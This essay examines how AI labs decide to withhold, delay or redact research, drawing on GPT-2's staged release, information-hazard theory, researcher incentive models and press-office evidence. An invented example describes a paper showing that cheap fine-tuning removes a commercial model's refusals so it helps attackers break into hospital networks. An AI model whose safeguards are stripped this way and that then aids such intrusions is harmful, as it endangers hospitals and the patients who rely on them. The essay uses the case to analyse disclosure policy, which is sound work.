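# Who should decide what an AI lab withholds from publication

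## What is decided when an AI lab restricts a publication

AI developers produce research papers, trained models, safety tests and incident records. Someone must decide whether outsiders may see each of these, how much of it, and when. A publication restriction is a decision to withhold, delay or redact one of these outputs, or to limit who can see it. AI researchers had long shared their work by custom, and many posted their code and trained models alongside their papers. Restriction became a subject of public debate in February 2019, when the San Francisco lab OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release most of it.

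### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of writing from the internet, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs, and on familiar topics about half of its attempts read reasonably well. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating samples. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights (the trained parameter values, which are needed to run it). It was concerned that people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment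 and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In the announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The idea of releasing the model in stages came in May. OpenAI's own report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the stages, and *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (The Next Web, 2019) gives the date of the last one.

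| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released | What it still held back |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Paper, sampling code, 124-million-parameter model | Dataset, training code, three larger models |
| May | 355-million model, sample outputs from all four models, part of the training text | The two largest models, except to selected partners |
| August | 774-million model, template agreement for sharing models | The 1.5-billion model, except to partners |
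| 5 November | 1.5-billion model, with code and weights | No model size |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

It is harder to establish who made the decision than what was decided. For his Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff under pseudonyms. A senior member he calls Cameron described a loose process in which many people in the organisation tried the model, shared samples on the internal chat and grew uneasy. Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Seven people wrote the February announcement, including some who built the model and some who worked on policy. They thank outside readers for comments on drafts but mention no reviewer independent of the project who could have overruled it.

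Cameron also describes a wider mix of motives than the announcement did. Staff were concerned about misuse, but they also meant the decision as a symbolic step toward changing publishing habits before more dangerous models arrived. In addition, they had read a January 2019 Google post that mentioned generating long, realistic articles, and they wanted to frame the subject before someone else did.

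Critics made two contrasting complaints. One was that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the day after the announcement that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, calling the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for media coverage. The other complaint was that a lab with "open" in its name had betrayed openness. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) recorded the suggestion that it rename itself "ClosedAI". The researcher Anima Anandkumar made both complaints in a tweet that Packt Hub reprinted, accusing OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of preventing others from reproducing the work.

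Later evidence does not show who was right. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. But the public had not had the full model until then, so one would expect no misuse whether the model was harmless or the delay worked. OpenAI monitored public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this could miss states and sophisticated criminals. Any protection the delay provided did not last. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a comparable model from scratch at about $20.

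### What a lab can hold back

OpenAI split its work on GPT-2 into parts and treated them differently, rather than publishing or withholding all of it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the parts of an AI project that researchers can release separately: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. A lab that sells models also holds training details, evaluation results (measurements of what a model can do and how often it misbehaves) and incident reports.

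Each part of a publication helps different people. Publication matters most to those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. Code helps the less skilled, because experts can reconstruct it from a paper. A deep insight helps strong groups that were close to finding it. Withholding GPT-2's weights while publishing the paper therefore slowed amateurs more than a well-funded state programme. Two master's students at Brown University still replicated the model and published their version in August 2019.

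Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe release as a choice of content, timing and distribution. Between full publication and silence, the main options are these:

- Partial publication, such as a paper without the weights. Redaction does the same thing inside one document, where the lab removes particular passages or figures.
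- An embargo, meaning a fixed delay before finished work appears. People who find flaws in software commonly warn the maker first and publish afterwards.
- Staged release, as with GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that no standard interval exists and that serious research on social effects can take anything from weeks to years.
- Hosted access, where people use a model on the developer's servers and cannot copy it. Stability AI started this way with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.
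- Circulation to chosen readers. OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models, with legal agreements on their use.
- Withholding the work but saying that it exists. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated the full GPT-2, announced that he would release it, and then decided against it.

Saying nothing about a result goes further than any of these, because outsiders do not learn that the lab had a decision to make. How much to publicize a result is a separate decision. Ordinary publication has never been completely open either. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that researchers already choose which results to promote and often leave out details needed for replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons.

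### Three grounds for one cut

Labs usually cite hazard when they publicly explain a restriction. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition doesn't specify who is harmed, and Bostrom's catalogue includes the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment. Calling a passage an information hazard therefore gives a public-interest reason for cutting it only if the lab means a hazard to the public, rather than commercial secrecy (competitors would gain) or reputation (the company would look bad).

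Suppose safety researchers at a lab write a paper showing that a short extra round of training, costing a few hundred dollars, removes the refusals from the company's best-selling model, which will then help people break into hospital networks. An appendix gives the training examples, the settings and the success rate against each version of the product. Three people at the lab strike the appendix from the draft, each for a different reason. A security reviewer objects that a criminal could follow it. A product manager objects that the examples and settings reveal how the company trains its models to refuse, which competitors would copy. The communications office expects headlines about an 83 percent failure rate in a product that hospitals buy.

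Each objector would want a different restriction. The security reviewer would accept publishing the success rates if the recipe were removed, so a lab acting on hazard alone would publish them. She would probably want the recipe sent privately to rival labs, whose models may share the weakness, and would allow it to be published once a fix was in place. The product manager wants to exclude those same labs as readers. The communications office has little objection to the settings, which few journalists will read, but it objects to the success rates, which a hospital needs in order to decide whether to keep using the product.

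Companies may legitimately keep trade secrets, and they understandably want to avoid bad publicity. But outsiders defer to claims of hazard in a way they don't defer to these two grounds, so a lab may be tempted to cite hazard even when it is not the real reason. Crootof calls this the pretext problem, and Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that labs could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Labs also have motives that don't fit neatly under any of the three grounds, such as the wish of OpenAI's staff to set an example with GPT-2.

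Even where the hazard is real, cutting material from a paper may not remove it. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, which lies in the specifics, from an idea hazard, which lies in the general idea and remains without any detail. If a lab deletes an appendix containing a recipe, readers can still learn that a cheap recipe exists. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, the risk from drawing notice to something dangerous, and observes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. The GPT-2 case offers slight evidence of this. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums and attributed the discussion to media coverage of the original announcement.

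### Who flags, assesses, rules and hears appeals

Someone first has to notice that a piece of work might need restricting. Someone then assesses the risk, and someone decides whether to restrict the work. A fuller process also allows an appeal. With GPT-2, staff who played with the model raised the concern informally. Assessment began inside OpenAI and later drew in the four partners. Cornell University, for instance, studied how credible readers found the text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI made the decision at every stage. Critics had no one to appeal to, though they could try to build the model themselves, as several groups did.

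The people who assess a publication's risks need not be the ones who decide whether to restrict it. An advisory reviewer makes a recommendation and management decides, while a binding reviewer can block or permit publication. Crootof lists who could weigh the risks (the research team, its institution, an independent board inside or outside it, a government, or an international body) and suspects that different harms may need different ones. An author may appeal a decision because they think the lab has cut too much, and a colleague may appeal because they think the lab is about to publish something dangerous. If only authors can appeal, the process can't correct the second kind of mistake.

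A conflict of interest, meaning a stake in the outcome that could bias the person who decides, can arise at every step. "Independent" review can refer to two protections against this. Reviewers are independent of the authors if they did not do the work and gain nothing from its publication, though the lab may employ them. They are independent of the lab if it cannot hire, dismiss, pay or overrule them in ways that depend on their findings.

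A lab's internal security team may be independent of a paper's authors but not of the company. It can catch a researcher who is too keen to publish, but it is badly placed to resist an executive who wants to suppress a damaging result. A university professor who co-writes the paper is in the opposite position, since the lab does not control her salary but she wants the paper published. Working outside the company does not guarantee independence from it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, warns that outside auditors could lose early access to a model if they share unflattering outputs. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access.

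### Why the two errors are not alike

A lab can err by publishing something dangerous or by withholding something that people needed to know. The usual argument for leaning towards caution is that a lab can release a withheld paper later, but cannot recall a published one that people have copied. Crootof calls this the Pandora's Box problem.

Let *q* be the chance that a further *t* months of study would turn up a decisive reason not to publish, *H* the harm that the lab would then avoid, and *c* the loss from each month in which people go without the work. As a rough estimate, waiting is worthwhile when *qH* is greater than *ct*. If *q* is 2 percent and *H* is 500 times *c*, a delay of less than ten months is worthwhile. If nobody uses the time to study the risk or prepare defences, *q* is close to zero and there is little reason to wait, even if the release is irreversible.

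The benefit of waiting also shrinks if attackers would get the knowledge anyway. If they would get it half the time, a benefit of ten months falls to five. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this reasoning where attackers could make the discovery themselves, but they reject the common argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing. Any lab could make that argument about any other, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

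The quantity *c* is harder to estimate, because publication also helps defenders. They may learn that they have a problem or get ideas for fixing it. In software this often favours disclosure, since programmers can write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe think the case for disclosure is weaker in AI, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, no patch could stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, though they don't count its other benefits, such as holding labs to account.

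That conclusion is weakest when the withheld document warns about a product already in use. In the invented case, hospitals rely on safeguards that barely work for as long as the success rates stay unpublished. Publishing later would not undo a break-in that happened while the lab was deciding. GPT-2 is a milder example. One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model was to improve detection of machine-written text. Its own detector caught only about 95 percent of that model's output, and OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system might need 99.9 percent or more. While the weights stayed private, most people who might have improved on that figure could not study the model directly.

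People are also more likely to notice a harmful release than a wrongly withheld document, because victims and critics can point to what was published. Wrongly withholding a warning may harm people too, but they can't connect their loss to a document they have never heard of. People could dispute OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 because the company had announced what it was keeping back and why.

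## How researchers' incentives affect their judgment of hazards

Researchers are usually the first people who could notice that their paper is dangerous, and they are among those who gain most if it is published. Employers judge researchers largely by their published work. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023), which looks at how several fields handle dangerous knowledge, notes that publications influence hiring decisions, salary negotiations and a scientist's wider reputation. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, adds tenure, grants and citations to the list in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021).

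Most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. If a lab holds a paper for six months, another group may publish the same result and collect the citations, which researchers call being scooped. Blocking a paper hurts its authors most when it is already finished, because they have spent months on it and have no publication to show future employers. An author who raises a concern about her own paper risks having it delayed or blocked. The Partnership on AI lists several fears that may keep researchers from raising concerns: losing funding, having the paper rejected on ethical grounds, being scooped during review, and facing a public backlash.

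Labs also gain from publishing, though less obviously. In *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish*, a personal essay, the industry researcher Hertzmann recalls a company lawyer who could not see why people who had just invented something wanted to tell all their competitors. One common answer is that publishing helps labs recruit, since good researchers want to publish and will work where they can. Wasil and colleagues add that published findings can attract investment.

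Hertzmann thinks the larger benefit of publishing is better research. Writing for sceptical strangers exposes gaps that researchers would rather ignore, and peer reviewers supply expert criticism that a company could hardly buy. Reviewers for a 2004 graphics conference rejected one of his papers partly because it handled some of the physics crudely. He and his co-authors fixed that part, the conference accepted the paper a year later, and he considers the new version far better. He expects researchers who write only for an internal archive to do much worse work on average. Publishing can also help a company find its own experts. As Hertzmann heard the story, Microsoft engineers working on the Kinect, a motion-sensing game system, searched the web for papers on estimating body pose and found that some of the best came from Microsoft's own research division.

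That is one practitioner's experience, and he offers anecdotes rather than a comparison of labs. If he is right, though, restricting publication hurts researchers' pride and also deprives their work of criticism that would have improved it. It would also mean that a research manager is not a neutral judge of her team's papers, even though she did not write them, because she uses them to recruit.

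### A model of the author's choice

A simple model shows how these gains can change a decision. Let *B* be the benefit of publication to society, *H* the harm if someone misuses the work, and *p* the probability of that misuse. Publication is worthwhile for society when *B* is greater than *pH*. The author also receives a private gain *b*, such as credit or a better job. Since the harm would fall mostly on strangers, she may count only a share *s* of it. She publishes when *B* + *b* is greater than *spH*.

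If publishing a paper has a benefit *B* = 10 and a probability *p* = 0.02 of causing harm *H* = 1000, the expected harm is 20. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real paper. Society should withhold the work because the expected harm exceeds the benefit. But if the author privately gains 5 from publishing and counts only half of the harm, she compares a benefit of 15 with a harm of 10 and publishes. The table shows the effects of private gain and of discounting harm separately.

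| The author's position | Weight for publishing | Weight against | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private gain, counts all the harm | 10 | 20 | Withhold |
| Private gain of 5, counts all the harm | 15 | 20 | Withhold |
| No private gain, counts half the harm | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Private gain of 5, counts half the harm | 15 | 10 | Publish |

With these numbers, career rewards lead an author to the wrong decision only if she already discounts the harm to others, and then even a small reward is enough.

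On the same figures, society should withhold the work whenever the chance of misuse is above 1 percent, but this author would withhold it only above 3 percent. Her incentives therefore lead her to publish work that should be withheld only when the chance is between 1 and 3 percent. In that range the right answer is least obvious, and she can most easily persuade herself that there is nothing to worry about.

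Incentives can also distort the estimate of *p*. An author who has no conscious wish to put others at risk may still estimate the chance of misuse at half of 1 percent when it is really 2 percent, partly because the lower figure lets her publish. She would then compare a benefit of 10 with an expected harm of 5 and publish in good conscience. A lab can compensate her for lost credit, but that remedy doesn't correct an estimate she sincerely believes.

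This result depends on the assumption that the author counts the whole public benefit but discounts the public harm. If she discounted both equally, she would count *B* as 5, and her total of 10 would only equal the harm she counts. The assumption seems reasonable for most researchers, who believe in the value of their work. The private gain can also be negative. Suppose a safety researcher has a finding worth 10 to the public, with an expected harm of 4, but trouble with her employer would make her private gain from publishing −7. Even if she counts all of the harm, she weighs a total benefit of 3 against a harm of 4 and doesn't publish, so the public misses a warning it should have had.

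A small bias in each group's judgment can matter a great deal when several groups make the same discovery. Suppose ten teams independently find a dangerous method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If each decides alone, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one publishes. Wasil and colleagues discuss this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious group decides for everyone.

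### What authors write about the harms of their own work

The main studies of how authors assess their own work examine what authors wrote when a conference required them to discuss the work's effects on society. These studies don't directly test whether authors understate risks, because they don't compare authors' estimates with those of independent experts who judged the same papers, or with what happened afterwards.

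In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them. The organisers gave mixed signals about whether candour could hurt a paper's chances. They said that they would not reject any paper solely because of its statement, but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds, and that year they rejected four after ethics advisers had reviewed them.

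For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". To compare the attention authors gave to good and bad effects, the researchers counted words related to "positive" and "negative", excluding negated positive words. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. For words related to "strength" and "limitation", the averages were 1.3 and 0.6. One statement in five contained no synonym for "negative".

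Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy. An author can describe a benefit, such as helping hospitals, without using any word for "positive", or describe a surveillance risk in detail with few words for "negative". Even a perfect count would not show whether incentives bias authors, because if most machine learning papers do more good than harm, honest authors will write more about the good.

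Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, closely read a random sample of 300 statements. Some authors listed only benefits. Others denied that any harm was possible, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". A common pattern was a long account of benefits followed by a brief caveat near the end. In one paper, the researchers argued that they had merely improved an existing capability and so were unlikely to help anyone misuse a technology that was already available. Nanayakkara and colleagues don't count how many statements left out or denied harms, so their study shows that this happens but not how common it is.

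In 9 percent of the sample, authors concluded that because their paper was theoretical, it had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 10 percent, authors also described their work as theoretical but discussed possible or indirect effects on society, so being far from any application evidently did not prevent authors from addressing consequences.

Self-interest is one explanation for the tilt towards benefits. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have an incentive to focus on minor risks, or on risks that do not threaten their own or their organisation's interests. They also offer more innocent explanations. Some authors may have misunderstood the task, because funding agencies ask for statements of "broader impacts" too and mostly want to hear about benefits. The official guidance was thin, and authors were not rewarded for spending the time a good statement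 takes. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of 50 researchers, most spent less than two hours on the statement and many regarded it as a burden.

The data also provide limited evidence about AI companies. Authors based only at universities wrote 61 percent of the papers, and authors based only in industry wrote 6 percent. The industry papers opted out slightly less often, 7 percent against 11, which does not suggest that commercial interests kept authors silent. However, only eight of the 122 industry papers opted out, too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

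Another explanation, suggested by interviews, is that many researchers do not look for harms. *That's important, but* (2023) found that the computer scientists it studied, who did applied research, considered unintended consequences important but did not try to anticipate them. In the model, an author who never asks about misuse behaves as if *p* were zero. She may not intend to hide anything, but she publishes her paper just as she would if she did.

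In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Discussion of harms now counted towards the page limit, but authors got an extra page to use as they wished. In the 2024 version, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. They should explain an answer of "no" or "not applicable", and point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use.

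Two papers from 2026 treat similar situations differently. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, which offers a more efficient way to diagnose how a network is training, answered "not applicable". It accepted that its method might speed up AI development and so share "the many risks of advancing AI", but said that none of those risks was specific to the work. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* also described its own impact as negligible, but answered "yes" because of clear potential harms in its field, which it described in the appendices.

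Two examples can't show what is typical, and neither answer is obviously wrong. The Partnership on AI advises authors to focus on what their own work adds and to cite other work for risks shared by the whole field. But if a thousand teams each contribute negligibly to a dangerous capability, each can truthfully report that it has little to disclose. Paper-by-paper self-assessment would then miss the risk even if every author were honest.

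The studies show that researchers tend to write more about the benefits of their work than its harms. Some leave harms out altogether, and many don't investigate them. Incentives that distort their judgment could explain this, but confusion, haste and a lack of interest would produce much the same pattern. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence that researchers underestimate the hazards of their own papers, and that they do so because they want to publish.

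### The case for trusting authors

There are still good reasons to leave the judgment with the authors. A researcher who has spent a year on a method knows which steps fail without tricks that the draft leaves out, and whether the result holds outside the small models she tested. A reviewer who spends an afternoon on the paper can easily be alarmed by its title when the method is useless to an attacker, or overlook a dull appendix that would save an attacker months of work. The Partnership on AI calls researchers the leading experts on their own work and notes that any institutional policy depends on the accuracy of the information they provide. It adds that researchers can protect their work from being mischaracterised by describing its risks themselves.

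Researchers also raise concerns voluntarily. OpenAI staff who worked with GPT-2 were among the first to worry about it. About 90 percent of the 2020 NeurIPS papers included some attempt at an impact statement, as did 75 percent of the theory papers, whose authors had explicit permission to skip it. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and the paper credited the individuals who had analysed the threats. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar case outside AI. Scientists who had found a new strain of bacteria that produced a highly lethal nerve toxin left its genetic sequence out of their paper and shared it with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin.

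Career incentives do not always favour publication. The Partnership on AI notes that researchers have drawn heavy criticism for work such as predicting sexual orientation from photographs of faces. A researcher who expects such criticism has a selfish reason to be careful. But this incentive works best for harms that are easy to see and to trace to a particular paper. If a new training method helps a criminal group three years later, hardly anyone will remember who published it.

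A 2019 survey suggests that many researchers would accept some check on their own judgment. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17 percent) answered at least part of the questionnaire. One question was whether research institutions, including companies, should practise "pre-publication review" of work with some chance of adverse impact. The questionnaire described this as a strong norm or policy of holding serious and well-informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Fifty-nine percent agreed, 20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it greater priority.

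The survey also covered how openly researchers should share seven aspects of their work, with each respondent shown three. Eighty-four percent said authors must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Views did not differ significantly between respondents in universities and industry. Researchers in 2019 were thus fairly relaxed about a lab keeping its weights private, but most would have resisted a reviewer who wanted to suppress the underlying idea.

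These answers date from when OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, before most of the public had used a language model. The respondents were more likely to work in academia than those who did not reply, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from two conferences may underrepresent industry researchers who work on products. The question also described a discussion, with no mention of a veto or of who would take part, so someone could agree with it and still expect the authors to make the final decision.

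The case for letting authors decide is strongest on technical matters, because they know what the method does and a reviewer who never speaks to them will make avoidable mistakes. But estimating *p* and *H* also requires some knowledge of criminals, hospitals and foreign intelligence services, and authors may not be experts on these. Wasil and colleagues observe that synthetic biologists, for example, do not by default learn to consider the security implications of their work. An author's expertise is a good reason to ask for her assessment, but even if she estimates the risk perfectly, she gains *b* from publishing and may discount the harm.

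### Keeping the credit without publishing

A lab can leave the decision with authors but try to change what they gain or lose by it. Wasil and colleagues make the most detailed proposal of this kind, which they call responsive release. It uses an old device for claiming a discovery without revealing it. When the seventeenth-century scientist Robert Hooke found the law of how springs stretch, he published the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv". Nobody could read the law from it, but he could later unscramble the letters to prove that he had already known the law when he published them.

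A digital timestamp does the same job for a whole paper, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that labs could record the stamps on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. The procedure would run as follows:

1. A team makes a discovery that may be dual-use, meaning that it could serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and writes a paper about it in the normal way.
2. The team timestamps the paper and places it in an encrypted private repository.
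3. It adds a short "security statement" explaining why it has not published.
4. If another group publishes the same finding, or one that is similar enough, the team releases its paper together with the statement.
5. If nobody does so within a set time, the team may choose to publish anyway.

Wasil and colleagues mainly have in mind findings that would help competitors build more powerful systems. One of their examples is the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Wasil and colleagues would also let a team apply for an exemption if it could show that publishing would do more good than harm, for instance because safety researchers needed the result.

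The proposers acknowledge the scheme's weaknesses. The team would probably have to share citations and press coverage with the group that published first. Someone has to decide when another paper is "similar enough", and if the team decides, it has an obvious interest in finding a match, because a match releases its own paper. The scheme could also delay information that improves safety, which is why there is an exemption.

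Timestamping a withheld paper preserves a claim to priority, but it doesn't help a researcher who is looking for a job this year and can't show anyone the paper. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a large company. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, if 500 employees know a secret and each has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping it, the chance of a leak is 92 percent. And if a rival's paper reveals less than the withheld one, a rule that automatically releases the withheld paper could give an attacker the missing details.

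In the model, the repository reduces what the author loses by waiting but doesn't make her care more about the harm. With the original numbers, the half of the harm that she counts equals the public benefit, so she will publish unless the repository preserves all of her private gain. If she counted 60 percent of the harm, or 12, she would wait as long as the repository preserved more than 60 percent of her private gain. The scheme should therefore work best on researchers who are already fairly conscientious and mainly worry about being scooped.

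### Making silence the default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the risks of advanced AI, tried to reduce the pressure on researchers to publish by adopting a rule of non-disclosure by default. Results stay inside the organisation unless it decides to release them. A researcher with doubts about a paper therefore doesn't have to do anything to keep it unpublished, whereas at most labs she would have to stop a publication that everyone expects.

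A default of withholding research need not be strict. On one sympathetic reading, if everyone involved in a research programme thinks it should obviously be public, they should publish it without any bureaucracy. The default is for the researcher who feels uneasy but can't yet say why. It removes the pressure to decide too early, but leaves the decision with the researchers. On this view, a lab must also make it socially pleasant to decide against publishing, since formal permission means little if colleagues treat the choice as a failure.

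"Obviously" safe is a weak standard because machine learning researchers work in a culture that rewards publication. Even people who support MIRI's approach expect many researchers to conclude too quickly that their work is safe. Requiring everyone on a team to agree is a useful check if members have different doubts, but much less useful if they all stand to benefit from publishing the same paper.

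A default of silence also makes the opposite error, withholding useful work, more likely. Such work may stay private because nobody gets round to releasing it, and outsiders won't know to ask. The research may also suffer if Hertzmann is right about the value of outside criticism. A company that uses papers to recruit would find recruiting harder, and it might apply the rule most faithfully to results it had commercial reasons to keep secret.

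### Rewarding authors who identify risks

The Partnership on AI recommends that research leaders publicly support and commend people who draw attention to the harms their work could cause. This addresses the fear of speaking up and takes little effort. The security statement in responsive release could have a similar effect, since it lets authors show later that they acted with care.

Praise alone is unlikely to persuade a researcher to withhold a valuable paper, because it does not make up for a lost job offer. In the original example, the reward for withholding would have to be worth more than 5, the private gain from publishing. Formal credit might come closer, for example if a lab counted a well-argued decision not to publish towards promotion, as it would count a paper. But researchers might then exaggerate hazards, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. A lab that rewards warnings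 therefore needs someone other than the author to check that they are sound.

### Reviewing the work before it is finished

Many of the incentives described so far are strongest at the end of a project, so a simple remedy is to ask about hazards sooner. Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers send a brief proposal to a review board before they start a project or write a paper. The Partnership on AI recommends considering possible consequences starting when a team is forming its ideas. It says this can be as formal as a standard approval process or as informal as regular conversations between researchers and their managers. It suggests, for example, a seminar in which some participants think of ways the work could do harm while others look for ways to prevent it.

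Researchers have little to lose by dropping a project at the proposal stage. Suppose a researcher counts 60 percent of the harm her work would cause. With a finished paper and a private gain of 5, she weighs a total benefit of 15 against a harm of 12 and publishes. If the project is still a proposal and she could easily work on something else, her private gain from this idea might be only 1. She still counts 60 percent of the harm, but she now weighs 11 against 12 and drops the project.

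Early review also leaves a team more options than review at the end. A team that plans to study attacks on safety training could test them on an old model instead of the company's current product, or develop a defence alongside the attack. Once the experiments are done, the lab can only publish, cut, delay or suppress the results. The Partnership on AI expects that conferences and journals should rarely need to withhold a paper if teams deal with risks in advance.

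Early review can miss hazards because nobody knows at the outset what a project will find. Hertzmann argues that the best research is often exploratory, and that people sometimes begin with one goal and end up with something completely different. People at OpenAI, for instance, became uneasy about GPT-2 when they tried the trained model, which does not exist when a team writes its proposal. A lab that relies on early review will therefore have to repeat it when the results come in, and by then the researchers will again have a paper they want to publish.

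## How communications, policy and legal staff shape what is published

At a large AI company, staff who took no part in the research often have to approve a finished paper before publication. Communications staff handle journalists and the company's public image. Policy staff deal with governments and lobby on proposed laws. Lawyers look for anything that might breach a statute or a contract, or that an opponent could use in court. These employees are independent of the authors, since they gain no citations from the paper, but not of the company, which pays them to protect its interests.

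### What the company wants from them

Google DeepMind's job advertisement for a *Senior Manager, Society, Safety & Responsibility Communications* gives a fair idea of what communications staff do. The manager translates technical ideas into accessible language, builds relationships with technology journalists, develops media plans "that serve Google and GDM's objectives", and ensures "a unified voice on global AI policy matters".

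Amanda Carl Pratt, who runs a team of 15 handling part of DeepMind's external communications, described the job differently in Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025). She said that overselling AI helps nobody, and that her team takes care to understand both the risks and the benefits of whatever it talks about. Both descriptions can be accurate. A press officer has a professional reason to be careful, because exaggerating loses her the trust of the journalists she depends on. But a researcher whose findings contradict the company's position on a new law makes work harder for anyone responsible for keeping its public statements consistent.

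Communications staff have reason to publicise results that make the company look impressive and to keep quiet about those that make it look bad. How a result makes the company look has little to do with how dangerous it is to the public, so following these incentives leads to the right decision only some of the time.

| | The result looks impressive | The result looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to publish | Staff favour publicity, which puts the public at risk | Staff favour silence and happen to be right |
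| Safe to publish | Staff favour publicity and are right | Staff favour silence, and the public misses something useful |

Results that make a lab look good but could also help criminals matter most for hazards. One example is a model that finds security holes faster than any human expert. Even if the lab keeps the method private, a prominent announcement can alert criminals to what is possible, creating what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

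Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is warning the public or advertising. In September 2026 Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people read the post as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from a possible stock market listing. Axios accepted neither reading, and pointed out that leading figures in AI had said similar things for years. Critics also accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2.

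### Evidence from university press offices

The best measurements of the pull towards publicity come from health research. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared each release with the paper behind it and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a release as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper did, for example by saying that one thing caused another when the paper reported only that the two tended to occur together.

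A third of the press releases exaggerated a causal claim, according to the summary in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*. The claim was overstated in 18 percent of news articles when the release was accurate, and in 81 percent when the release exaggerated. An obvious explanation is that the releases misled the journalists, but the comparison doesn't prove this, because journalists and press officers might both have been tempted to exaggerate the same parts of the same papers.

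There was little evidence that exaggeration in press releases brought more coverage. Press officers are not solely to blame for it, since scientists approve their universities' releases, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the researchers say they believe that most exaggeration is not deliberate and comes from a wish to be clear, accessible and striking.

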